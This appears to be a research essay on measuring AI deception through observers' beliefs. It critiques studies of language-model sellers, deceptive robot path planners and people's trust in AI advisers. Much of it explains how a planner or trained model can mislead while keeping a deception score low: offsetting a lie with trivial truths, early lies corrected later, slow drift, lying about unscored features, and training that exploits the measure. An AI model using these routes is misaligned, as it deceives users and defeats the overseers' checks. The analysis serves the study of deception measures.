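Sixty dialogues are too few to separate the top two measures. Both are scored on the same dialogues, so the significance of a gap between them depends on how closely their scores correlate. A gap of 0.05 would be significant at the 5% level only if the scores correlated at about 0.95 or more. If they correlated at 0.8, it would take around 220 dialogues. The gap between belief misalignment and the judge's deception rating is large enough to be significant. The researchers also say that belief misalignment was the best match in all four tasks, but they give only one overall correlation per measure. Even separate correlations would be weak support, because with 15 dialogues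 per task, a correlation of 0.788 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.93.

### Whose beliefs did the study measure?

In the 2025 study, a language model read each dialogue and guessed what the listener, another language model, now believed about each feature. No person reported a belief. The prompt specified a single integer, so each belief in the published examples is either 0 or 1. These values cannot test the log score or the shift in log-odds, because any error would make both infinite. The description of the method is also unclear about whether the guessing model was given the true facts, which could have biased its guesses.

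Two of the published examples suggest that the guesses were poor. In one, a charity worker talks about a planned community kitchen and never mentions that the charity has no established team and has not yet helped 100 children. Belief misalignment is 0.25, which fits the researchers' view that the worker was deceptive, and they attribute it to these omissions. But according to the listed beliefs, the donor was wrong about both points from the start, so the omissions added nothing to the score. The whole 0.25 comes from the last estimate, in which the donor, who had just offered $1.50, suddenly doubts that the kitchen is planned and believes that the charity has high administrative costs.

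In the other example, a nutritionist truthfully recommends exercise, and the patient concedes that it has benefits but prefers not to do it. In the final estimate, the patient believes that exercise does not boost energy. This seems to mistake a preference for a belief, and it accounts for half of the score of 0.33.

The researchers also told each of eight models to be honest in some dialogues and to lie in others, which provides another check on the measure. They report 31 pairs of averages. Belief misalignment was higher under the instruction to be honest in 13 pairs and equal in two. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct selling a house, it was 0.75 when the model was told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. The researchers suggest that models may overcorrect, adding so many caveats that they confuse the listener. Errors in estimating beliefs would also produce this pattern. Whatever the cause,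 the measure often fails to distinguish models told to lie from models told to be honest, so it needs more validation than 60 rated dialogues.

The study also treats features as independent, so the listener cannot infer one from another. The researchers left out such inferences because annotators would have found the dialogues hard to rate, but they describe cases that the study therefore misses. For example, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. Or a seller falsely calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms. A belief measure should have its greatest advantage over counting falsehoods in cases like these, where a true statement creates a false belief or a false statement creates a true one.

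All eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier. The human ratings are still useful evidence of what people consider deceptive, but the ranking of the measures may not last. Four of the five measures and the falsehood count depend on how well a language model judges an utterance or guesses a belief, so a stronger model could improve any of them.

### What became of zero

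Belief misalignment can be negative, yet the 2025 study reports it on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.41 across models and tasks. According to the study, raw scores for housing generally ran from −1 to 0.5 and were "later normalized", but it gives no formula. Readers therefore cannot tell which reported score means that the listener's beliefs were no better or worse than before. The table shows three possible normalization methods, applied to the reported housing average of 0.42.

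| Method | Score for no change | Average raw score implied by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch the range −1 to 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| Stretch a symmetric range, −1 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Set negative scores to zero, then divide by 0.5 | 0 | 0.21, ignoring improvements |

The average listener ended up closer to the truth under either kind of stretching. Only the last method makes 0.42 a sign that listeners were misled on average, because it discards every case in which the speaker helped.

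On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues describe models trained with human feedback as "43% away from the truth on average", while their paper calls the same figure a rate of deception. The figure is a rescaled change in belief, so neither description fits. Percentage comparisons, such as the 77.6% reduction the researchers report after training a model against the measure, also require the measure to have a meaningful zero.

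The correlation of 0.788 is safer to rely on because stretching and shifting all the scores by the same amounts would not change it, although rescaling each task separately or discarding negative scores would. For the same reason, a high correlation does not show at what score misleading begins, so these ratings cannot provide the threshold for a planner meant to follow the rule "never leave the observer worse off".

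### Guessing where a robot is going

Experiments on deceptive movement ask observers directly what they believe, so they don't need a model to estimate it. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) describes a planner that predicts the probability an observer would assign to each possible goal. For a type of deception called exaggeration, it picks the route that keeps the true goal's probability as far as possible below that of the most likely decoy. The researchers showed 320 people part of a route through a grid with two goals, then asked which goal the agent was heading for and how confident they were. The planner's routes produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as routes from an older method that improves a path through small local changes.

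In a second experiment, 240 people chose among four goals, naming the most likely and the second most likely. The new planner and the local method did not differ significantly on first guesses or on confidence in wrong guesses. But people who saw the new planner's routes were significantly more likely to miss the true goal with both guesses.

Asking for a second guess can reveal differences in belief that the first guess does not show. Suppose one observer assigns probability 0.35 to the true goal and 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1 to the three decoys, while another assigns 0.05 to the true goal and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 to the decoys. Both guess wrong with 40% confidence, but only the first observer's second guess is the true goal. The probabilities they assign to the true goal differ by a factor of seven, a log ratio of 1.95 nats.

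Confidence ratings help show whether an observer is convinced of something false or just confused. After the plain lie, a worker would name bench B with 80% confidence. After spread doubt, the worker would name B or C with 45% confidence. A rating of 4 out of 5 for deceptiveness would not show which of these had happened, or which false goal the observer had in mind. Chen and colleagues lost some of this detail in their later experiment by merging correctness and confidence into a single score. Even when confidence is reported separately, a five-point scale is too coarse for calculating a log score. Savas and colleagues compared planners, not measures of belief.

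In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021), 60 students each watched 20 runs of a simulated robot approaching one of two targets, while moving a slider toward the target they expected it to reach. "Error" is the slider's average distance from the true target. If the slider is read as a probability, this is the average probability placed on the false state. "Confusion" adds up the slider's movements in either direction, giving more weight to later ones, so it is similar to unsigned belief change. Someone who stays at the wrong target throughout has the maximum error and no confusion, while someone who keeps switching may have an error of 0.5 and high confusion. Unsigned change therefore measures indecision rather than falsehood.

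Half of the students saw a robot that varied its tricks to stay unpredictable. Their average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57, about what they would have got by leaving the slider untouched, yet they rated deception at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot had hardly misled them relative to their starting belief, but an honest robot would presumably have let them do much better than chance. Their rating therefore fits an honest baseline better than the prior. The evidence is weak because the students gave a single rating after all 20 rounds, had seen the robot feint, and were rating how its deceptiveness had changed.

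### Beliefs before and after talking to an AI

Recent experiments on persuasion record people's own beliefs on questions with known answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the model always disagreed with the student, and it was right about half the time.

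Students' accuracy on that last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. On this scale, 0% means undecided, so these figures correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.88 for the chosen answer. If every student had held the average confidence, the measures would give very different accounts of the change:

| Measure | Average movement against the truth |
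|---|---|
| Plain difference in probability | 0.02 |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.13 |
| Log ratio | 0.47 |

The plain difference is small because the students who were talked into the right answer nearly offset those who were talked out of it. The log ratio is large because it penalizes confident errors far more than it rewards confident right answers. Real scores would be even worse, and a single student who was 100% sure of a wrong answer would make the average log score infinite. Anyone who uses the log score on people's stated beliefs has to decide how to handle such answers.

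Jones and colleagues also asked students to rate the adviser, and their ratings show a limit of asking people who were misled. With feedback, students could tell how often the adviser had been wrong but not why. When it had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate misleading almost equally as explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). In a second experiment without feedback, an adviser with the same record persuaded students 89% of the time in the last conversation, compared with 90% for one that had always been right, and ratings of deliberate deception did not differ significantly between the two. People who have been successfully deceived have little reason to report it, so low ratings from users are poor evidence that a system does not mislead.

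Other studies include one or two parts of a full comparison. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people's probability for the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75 after they saw a language model's guess. The study's regression coefficient, 1.02, equals the shift in log-odds between those two probabilities, so the study reports two of the measures for the same people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an AI that always gave the right answer raised people's accuracy in a fact-checking task from 63.3% to 80.0%, and their beliefs moved toward the ends of the scale. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses mean squared error to score people's beliefs before they received an AI's recommendation. The median participant scored 0.267, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

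*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their belief in a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, talked to an AI about it, and rated their belief again. Those whom the AI had tried to convince then had a corrective conversation and rated their belief a third time. A planner could use data like these to estimate how much of a false belief remains after correction, which none of the four measures takes into account.

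No study appears to compare the log score, log-odds and KL divergence on people's beliefs, or to test which of them best matches judgments of deception. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) comes closest, but its observers are language models. It reports how a model's probabilities change when someone asserts an answer, using both the change in log score and the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new. The divergence has no honest baseline, so, like unsigned belief change, it measures how far a belief moved but not whether it moved toward the truth. By the same formula, moving from the even prior to the plain lie scores 0.46 nats, and moving to the "more than honest" belief scores 0.70. The change in log score is 1.20 away from the truth for the lie and 0.99 toward it for the "more than honest" belief.

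A comparison with people would have to use cases in which the measures disagree. Raters could compare a worker who is convinced of bench B with one who is undecided between B and C, to show whether raters consider anything beyond the probability of the truth. They could compare a robot that stays silent with one that makes its destination clearer than usual, since KL divergence from the honest posterior penalises the clearer robot more. They could also judge a robot that rules out bench C but leaves the worker less sure of A than its ordinary route would have.

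## How a planner can satisfy each measure and still mislead

A designer can build any of the four measures into a planner as a limit or a penalty. A limit rules out every plan that scores above a threshold, while a penalty subtracts the score from the reward the planner expects. Both need one score for a whole plan, so the planner averages over the states it might face and adds up changes in belief over time, and often across propositions too. It also has to predict the observer's beliefs using its own model of the observer. Any of these steps can give a misleading plan a low score.

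A penalty also has a simpler weakness, because the planner may gain more from a lie than the penalty takes away. Suppose a robot loses ten minutes of credit for each unit of plain difference in probability. If the honest posterior gives the true bench 0.6, the robot can lose at most six minutes for a lie, so it will tell any lie that saves seven. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) face the same difficulty in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, where the agents are meant to hide their goals. The researchers add deception to the reward with a chosen weight, and they remark that the weight is hard to set because the two quantities differ in size.

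### Averaging over states

A planner usually chooses a policy before it knows which state it will face. The natural limit is then that the observer's log score, averaged over all states and messages, must be no worse than the prior's. If the observer models the policy correctly, every policy satisfies this limit.

To prove this, take s as the true state. The policy produces message m with probability π(m | s), and Bayes' rule gives P(s | m)/P(s) = π(m | s)/P(m), where P(m) is the message's overall probability. The average gain in log accuracy when s is true is therefore

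Σ π(m | s) ln[π(m | s)/P(m)], summed over messages m

This is the KL divergence from the distribution of messages the observer gets in state s to the distribution it gets overall, so it can't be negative. Its average over the states is the mutual information between state and message, which measures how much the messages reveal about the state, in nats. This average is zero if the messages reveal nothing about the state and positive otherwise, however many of them are lies.

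Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the result for the probability of the true state as well as for its logarithm. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked knew the result, although I. J. Good had published the logarithmic version in 1965 and credited it to Turing. *Posterior Probabilities* (2020) goes further and compares whole distributions. It shows that someone who knows the true state always thinks the observer is more likely to end up assigning that state a high probability than the observer thinks.

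Fallis and Lewis's two-state game shows that the average guarantees little. The states are equally likely, and the receiver knows how often the sender uses each of three messages.

| True state | Message | Chance in that state | Probability of the truth afterwards | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | M1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.29 |
| First | M3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second | M1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | −0.41 |
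| Second | M2 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Second | M3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average gain is 0.22 nats in the first state, 0.11 in the second and 0.16 overall. But in three plays out of 16, the second state is true and the sender uses M1, which cuts the probability of the truth from 1/2 to 1/3. Under Fallis and Lewis's payoffs, the receiver then picks an act that earns him nothing, when he would have earned 6 by ignoring the sender. His average payoff over the whole game still rises from 6 to about 7.1, so averaging the payoffs hides the harm too.

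Rarer lies can be much worse. Suppose a part is equally likely to go to bench A or bench B. The robot always announces B correctly, but on one in 99 trips to A it falsely announces "B". A worker who knows these rates gives A a probability of only 0.01 after hearing "B". The average gain over all trips to A is still 0.65 nats, compared with 0.69 if the robot were always honest.

Turing's result about factors in favour of a false hypothesis limits how often this can happen. A worker with an accurate model can reach 0.01 on at most one trip to A in 99, so this robot is already at the limit. Francetich and Kreps derive a looser limit, the logarithm of the starting probability divided by the logarithm of the final one, which allows 15% of trips here.

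The same guarantee holds for log-odds against any single rival. It also holds for the Brier score and belief misalignment when they are averaged over states as well as messages. It does not hold for KL divergence from the honest posterior, because that baseline comes from a different policy, but averaging reduces that score just as much. If the truthful policy would have revealed A, the one lie scores 4.6 nats by itself and 0.05 nats when averaged over the 99 trips.

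Applying the limit to each message in each state fixes this, but it is very restrictive when the change in belief is measured from the prior. With only two states, a message that the robot sends in both must leave the worker's belief unchanged, because raising the worker's belief in one state lowers it in the other. Every message must therefore either reveal the state with certainty or reveal nothing about it.

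Such a limit would also ban honest evidence that happens to move belief toward falsehood, like the six thrown with Good's fair die. Measuring each message from the honest posterior allows an honest report of the throw and still rules out the robot's rare lie. This takes more computation, because the planner has to check every branch of its plan, including those so unlikely that it could safely have ignored them when computing an average.

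### Adding over time

Belief misalignment depends only on the listener's first and last beliefs because, as Abdulhai and colleagues point out, the signed changes in between cancel. Successive changes in the log ratio and in the log-odds cancel in the same way. Suppose a robot announces "B" at nine o'clock, the worker walks to B, and 20 minutes later the robot says enough to bring the worker to the honest posterior. All four measures are then zero relative to that posterior, although the worker has lost 20 minutes.

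A designer could limit the shift toward falsehood in the final belief, at the worst moment, in the largest single step, or summed over all moments. The table compares these four measures for four plans of four steps each. Honest conduct would have kept the worker's probability for the true bench at 0.6 throughout, and the scores are log ratios against that baseline.

| Plan | P(A) after each step | Final | Worst moment | Largest step | Sum |
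|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early lie, late correction | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 5.38 |
| Brief lie | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Late lie | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Slow drift | 0.38, 0.24, 0.16, 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 4.48 |

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, a limit on the final belief allows the first two plans. A limit on single steps allows the slow drift, which leaves the worker as badly misled as the late lie does. A limit of ε per step allows a total of nε over n steps, and a planner can add steps by splitting one statement into several.

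A limit on either the worst moment or the sum excludes all four plans. Both limits require the planner to work out what honest conduct would have led the worker to believe at every moment. The worst-moment limit treats a false belief that lasts a second the same as one that lasts all day. The sum accounts for duration, but it lets the planner trade how false a belief is against how long it lasts, and someone has to decide how much each moment counts.

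The choice of when deception counts most can change the plan. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* gives deception a weight that varies over the journey. In three runs, the weight switches abruptly, rises gradually or falls gradually, and the routes differ only because of this timing. The falling schedule puts most of the feinting toward the false goal near the start. A designer who penalised deception most heavily near the end of a plan would encourage the same early feints. It would be more sensible to weight each moment by the chance that the observer is about to act, if the planner can predict that.

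Timing also affects tests on people. In their four-goal experiment, Savas and colleagues had each participant judge a route at one of four stages, with 20 people for each combination of planner and stage. The difference between planners depended on the stage, both for wrong guesses and for confidence in them. An evaluator who questions observers only once may therefore get very different results from one who asks earlier or later.

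### Deceptive steps, density and extent

Path-planning research has its own ways of scoring a whole route. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (not the 2025 paper of almost the same name), Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. They call a step truthful if the observer considers the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. They measure the deception at a step as the probability of the leading false goal minus that of the real one. This is 0.7 for the plain lie and 0.35 for spread doubt.

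Two further measures describe the route as a whole. Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps. Extent is how much of the journey the agent has completed at the last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. To calculate it, Masters and Sardina subtract the shortest distance from the last deceptive point to the goal from the shortest distance from the start to the goal, so wandering does not increase extent.

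Deceiving an observer for longer is different from deceiving it until the agent is closer to its goal. Suppose one route stops being deceptive at step 312, with 200 steps left, and another stops at step 203, with 10 left. The first deceives for longer, but the second gets the agent much closer to its goal before the observer catches on, which is what matters to the VIP.

These measures are useful for planning deception but work poorly as limits on it. A robot can lower its density by taking extra truthful steps. If it takes 50 deceptive steps and then 10 truthful ones, its density is 0.1. Another 90 truthful steps beside the goal lower the density to 0.01 without undoing any of the deception. Extent leaves out everything before the last deceptive point, so a robot could circle a false goal for an hour, return to where it started, go straight to the real goal, and have an extent of about zero.

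Both measures also fail to compare a route with the one an honest robot would take. A tie between goals counts as deceptive, so when all goals are equally likely, even an honest robot's route is deceptive at its first point. A limit on the observer's final belief alone would allow every route, because an observer who sees the whole route always sees the robot arrive.

A better limit would add up the size of the deception at every step and subtract the same sum for the honest route. The planner then has to run its observer model over two routes instead of one, and it needs a way to compare routes of different lengths.

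Masters and Sardina show that the map can limit extent. They assume an observer who judges each goal by how much closer or further away it has become since the start. Every step within a certain radius of the real goal is then truthful. If the start is 100 metres from the goal and the radius is 30 metres, no route can have an extent above 70. This limit depends on the assumption about the observer.

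### Adding over propositions

A planner can offset a lie about an important matter by telling the truth about minor ones. Suppose a house has five listed features and a buyer gives each a probability of 0.5. The seller lies about whether the foundations are sound, then tells the truth about the colour of the door, the make of the boiler, the age of the fence and the shape of the letterbox. Like the naive listener in the model by Abdulhai and colleagues, the buyer takes each statement to be true with probability 1 − ε.

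| Measure, with the prior as baseline | ε | Lie | Four truths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 0.05 | +0.45 | −1.80 | −1.35 |
| Log ratio | 0.05 | +2.30 | −2.57 | −0.26 |
| Sum of distances | 0.01 | +0.49 | −1.96 | −1.47 |
| Log ratio | 0.01 | +3.91 | −2.73 | +1.18 |

Dividing the first total by five utterances gives a belief misalignment of −0.27, so by this measure the conversation clearly helped the buyer. A lie is harder to offset under the log ratio because each truth can contribute at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the lie's penalty grows as the buyer becomes more trusting. When ε is 0.01, the lie outweighs the four truths, but two more truths would be enough to offset it.

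Using an honest baseline removes the offset if an honest seller would have mentioned all five features. The buyer would then have known about the letterbox anyway, so the truths do not reduce the sum of distances relative to the baseline, and the lie adds 0.9 to it when ε is 0.05. If an honest seller would not have mentioned the letterbox, the truths reduce the sum as before. KL divergence from the honest posterior does not have this problem. For independent features, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each feature. None of these can be negative, so a truth about one feature cannot offset a lie about another.

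For the other measures, a designer could count only the features on which the buyer has moved away from the truth, but this would make the score sensitive to noise. Suppose a language model estimates the buyer's beliefs, as in the 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, and misreads each feature one time in ten. A seller who says nothing would have an expected score of 5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.45 before dividing by the number of utterances, because only errors toward falsehood would count. Under the signed sum, errors in the two directions cancel on average. Counting only moves away from the truth would also stop a doctor from giving a simplified explanation that corrects four serious misunderstandings and creates a trivial one.

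A planner under pressure to lower its score also has a reason to mislead about anything the score does not cover. In the house-showing task, the score covers only the size of the house, the garage, the noise, the basement and the backyard, so a seller could falsely claim that the roof is new without changing the score. Abdulhai and colleagues kept the list of features short because the task was already complex and people had to rate the dialogues. A designer could instead draw the questions at random from a long list that the planner never sees, but would then have to estimate many more beliefs, most of which will be irrelevant.

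### Features that go together

One belief can change another, as when a truthful remark that a house has many bathrooms leads a buyer to expect many bedrooms too. Say the house has few bedrooms and the buyer starts with these probabilities:

| | Many bedrooms | Few bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Many bathrooms | 0.4 | 0.1 (true) |
| Few bathrooms | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The remark rules out the bottom row, and the probabilities in the top row become 0.8 and 0.2. The buyer's probability for "many bedrooms" has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, so a buyer who needs bedrooms will now come to see a house that lacks them.

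A planner that treats the features as independent will not predict this, because in its model the remark leaves the buyer's belief about the bedrooms at 0.5. Giving the planner a better model is not enough, because the remark still satisfies the measures. The buyer's error about bathrooms falls by 0.5 and the error about bedrooms rises by 0.3, so the sum of distances improves by 0.2. The probability of the true state doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the log ratio improves by 0.69. The odds of the true state against any other state do not fall either.

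The harm shows up when the remark is compared with what an honest seller would have said, or when only the buyer's belief about bedrooms is scored. An honest seller who mentioned both facts would have made the buyer nearly certain of the true state, so the remark falls short by up to ln 5, or 1.61 nats. According to the 2025 study, in general, more correct information always raises the buyer's expected reward when the features are independent and the buyer believes the seller, but true information can lower it when beliefs about different features are connected.

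Modelling the connections is difficult. Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The planner would also need to know which features this buyer associates with each other. It would be simpler for the planner to ask the buyer about bedrooms before the visit, though the question itself may reveal what the planner is doing.

### Different observers, different beliefs

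Everything so far assumes that the planner predicts the observer's beliefs correctly. The guarantee about averages also assumes that the observer has the right model of the planner. Fallis and Lewis make this second assumption in their games, where the receiver responds as if he knew the sender's strategy. They do so to show that deception does not depend on an ill-informed victim, and they note that their analysis does not require the assumption.

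When the observer is wrong, the guarantee fails by a definite amount. Let π be the policy the planner actually follows, π̂ the policy the observer expects, and P̂ the observer's overall probabilities for the messages. The average gain in log accuracy when s is true becomes

D(π(· | s)‖P̂) − D(π(· | s)‖π̂(· | s))

The second term is the loss from the observer's mistake, and it can exceed the first. Suppose A and B are equally likely and the worker thinks the robot would announce "B" on only 10% of trips to A, but it does so on all of them. The first term is ln 2 = 0.69 and the second is ln 10 = 2.30, so the worker loses 1.61 nats on every trip to A.

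The same announcement can also move two workers' beliefs in opposite directions. In the next table, the part is going to A. The naive worker thinks the robot announces the right bench 90% of the time. The sceptical worker thinks its announcements have nothing to do with the destination. The third worker suspects a trick and expects to hear "B" on 80% of trips to A and 30% of trips to B.

| Worker | P(A) after the lie, "B" | P(A) after the truth, "A" | Log ratio of the lie, from the prior | Log ratio of the lie, from the honest posterior |
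|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Sceptical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 0.73 | 0.22 | −0.37 | −1.19 |

A planner that assumes every worker is suspicious will count its lies as helpful. If the worker is naive, the actual log ratio is 1.61 instead of the predicted −0.37. This error affects all four measures, because each takes a predicted belief as input, and it is especially useful to a planner whose objective favors lying.

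A plan that is optimal for an assumed observer is optimal in practice only if the real observer reasons the same way, which Liu and colleagues consider unlikely. An observer may be naive, aware of the deception or somewhere in between, and an aware observer must have some model of how the agent deceives. They therefore designed two agents that do not model a specific observer. The ambiguous agent picks actions that would make sense for several goals, and the irrational agent mixes honest behaviour with irrational behaviour. They tested both on a naive computer program and on 69 people whom they describe as non-naive. Both agents hid their goals better than an honest agent did, and the irrational agent hid them better than the ambiguous one but earned less. If agents can mislead people without modelling them, the lack of a good observer model does not prevent deception, although it does prevent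 anyone from scoring the deception in advance.

Real listeners also don't fit any of the simple types exactly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain when only one side knew the facts. The informed side was systematically dishonest, and the uninformed side was mildly credulous but stuck close to its prior beliefs. A planner would overestimate a lie's effect on such a listener if it assumed full trust, and underestimate it if it assumed full suspicion.

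One repair is to score each act for several kinds of observer and apply the limit to the worst result. If the baseline is the prior, the robot can't say anything, because "B" misleads the naive worker and "A" misleads the suspicious one. If the baseline is the honest posterior, the robot can tell the truth, which scores zero for all three workers, while the lie scores 2.20 for the naive one. The remaining drawback is that the planner will have to avoid any act that would mislead even an improbable observer.

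The honest baseline also fails to account for lost trust. A lie that nobody believes scores zero, so a planner can lie to sceptics without penalty, even though each lie gives people a reason to distrust the next announcement. Suppose a naive worker catches the robot lying several times and becomes the sceptical worker in the table. An honest "A" would once have brought this worker's belief to 0.9 but now leaves it at 0.5. The planner computes the honest posterior from the worker's current level of trust, so the shortfall is zero. To include the lost trust, the planner would have to simulate how much the worker would trust the robot if it had always been honest.

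### When the observer cannot imagine the planner's strategy

Some observers give the truth zero probability whatever the planner does. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, model agents that reason about each other to a limited depth. Each agent can simulate agents at lower levels but cannot represent an agent above it.

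Their main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender is either choosing offers at random or following a simple rule with one of two thresholds for how much to keep. A sender following the rule opens with an offer close to zero, and refusals can push them to raise it, whereas refusing a random sender achieves nothing.

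A sender one level deeper takes advantage of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the receiver does not treat a run of low ones as evidence against randomness and keeps accepting. Through all 12 rounds, it believes the sender is random. On average the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on its threshold.

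The measures work poorly in this case because "a deeper sender pretending to be random" is not among the receiver's hypotheses, so its probability starts and stays at zero. The plain difference is therefore zero for every offer, and the log ratio and the log-odds are undefined. Alon and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring a coarser question that the receiver does consider, which is whether the sender is random or has a threshold. They count a belief as false during any set of rounds in which some wrong type is at least as probable as the right one. This gives a usable score, but someone must pick the closest hypothesis the receiver has.

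They also define a regret that does not depend on the observer's hypotheses. It compares the reward the observer expects from its own choices with the reward it would get if it reasoned two levels deeper, enough to see through the deception. Unlike the honest posterior, which reflects what the agent could have revealed, this baseline reflects what the observer could have worked out. To use it, a planner has to simulate a mind more sophisticated than its own model of the observer. The depth of reasoning also has no natural limit, since an agent that reasoned even more deeply could fool this more sophisticated observer.

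The victim cannot calculate this regret, so Alon and colleagues estimate it as the reward the victim received minus the reward it expected. A receiver who believes the offers are random and accepts them all expects 0.5 per round, so an offer of 0.2 gives an estimate of −0.3. A truly random sender that offered 0.2 would produce the same estimate, so one round is not enough to tell bad luck from deception. If the deceiver had first persuaded the receiver to expect 0.2, the estimated regret would be zero.

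### Training against the measure

A planner can use any of these weaknesses without knowing about them, because training that rewards low scores will favour whatever behaviour lowers the score. In a 2025 study, Abdulhai and colleagues tested such training directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to play the seller in the house-showing task. They used 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and 2,400 for evaluation. KTO, REINFORCE and PPO in the table are algorithms for training a model from scores.

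| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| REINFORCE, penalising misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, penalising misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

With PPO, belief misalignment was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. But training started from the base model, which scored 0.42, so training itself reduced misalignment by 74%.

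Task reward was also a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as "without significant sacrifice to task performance". Scores varied a lot between dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26, but with only 100 scored dialogues per model, the gap would still be nearly four standard errors.

Some or all of this loss may come from the training methods rather than from greater honesty. In the table, the seller trained with KTO purely for task reward also ended up with a reward of 0.40, even though it misled buyers about as much as the base model did. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the reward at 0.52.

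The more serious problem is that the same measure served as both the penalty and the test. A seller that had become honest would score low, but so would one that misled buyers about the roof or offset an important lie with several small truths. Talking for longer would also lower the score, because the measure divides by the number of utterances. A seller could also have learned phrases that the judging model misreads. The scores don't distinguish between these sellers. The result shows that training can lower this measure a great deal, but it doesn't rule out that the training exploited a weakness in the measure.

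Keeping a trained model close to the original does not necessarily prevent it from becoming more deceptive. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained bargaining models to maximise their own gains while holding them near the base model with a KL penalty, and deception still increased. The penalty compares the words the two models are likely to produce, so unlike KL divergence from the honest posterior, it does not measure the listener's beliefs.

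A stronger test would score the trained seller with a measure not used in its training. Raters could judge the new dialogues, or people could play the buyer and then answer questions about features the seller was never penalised for. The task should change as well. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured how often language models deceived customers in eight kinds of service. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely deceived customers in most of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B did so much more widely, and deception was most common in different services for different models. A low score at selling houses is therefore weak evidence about what the same seller would do elsewhere. Once developers start choosing between models by their scores on the second measure, they are training against that one too, and need a third.
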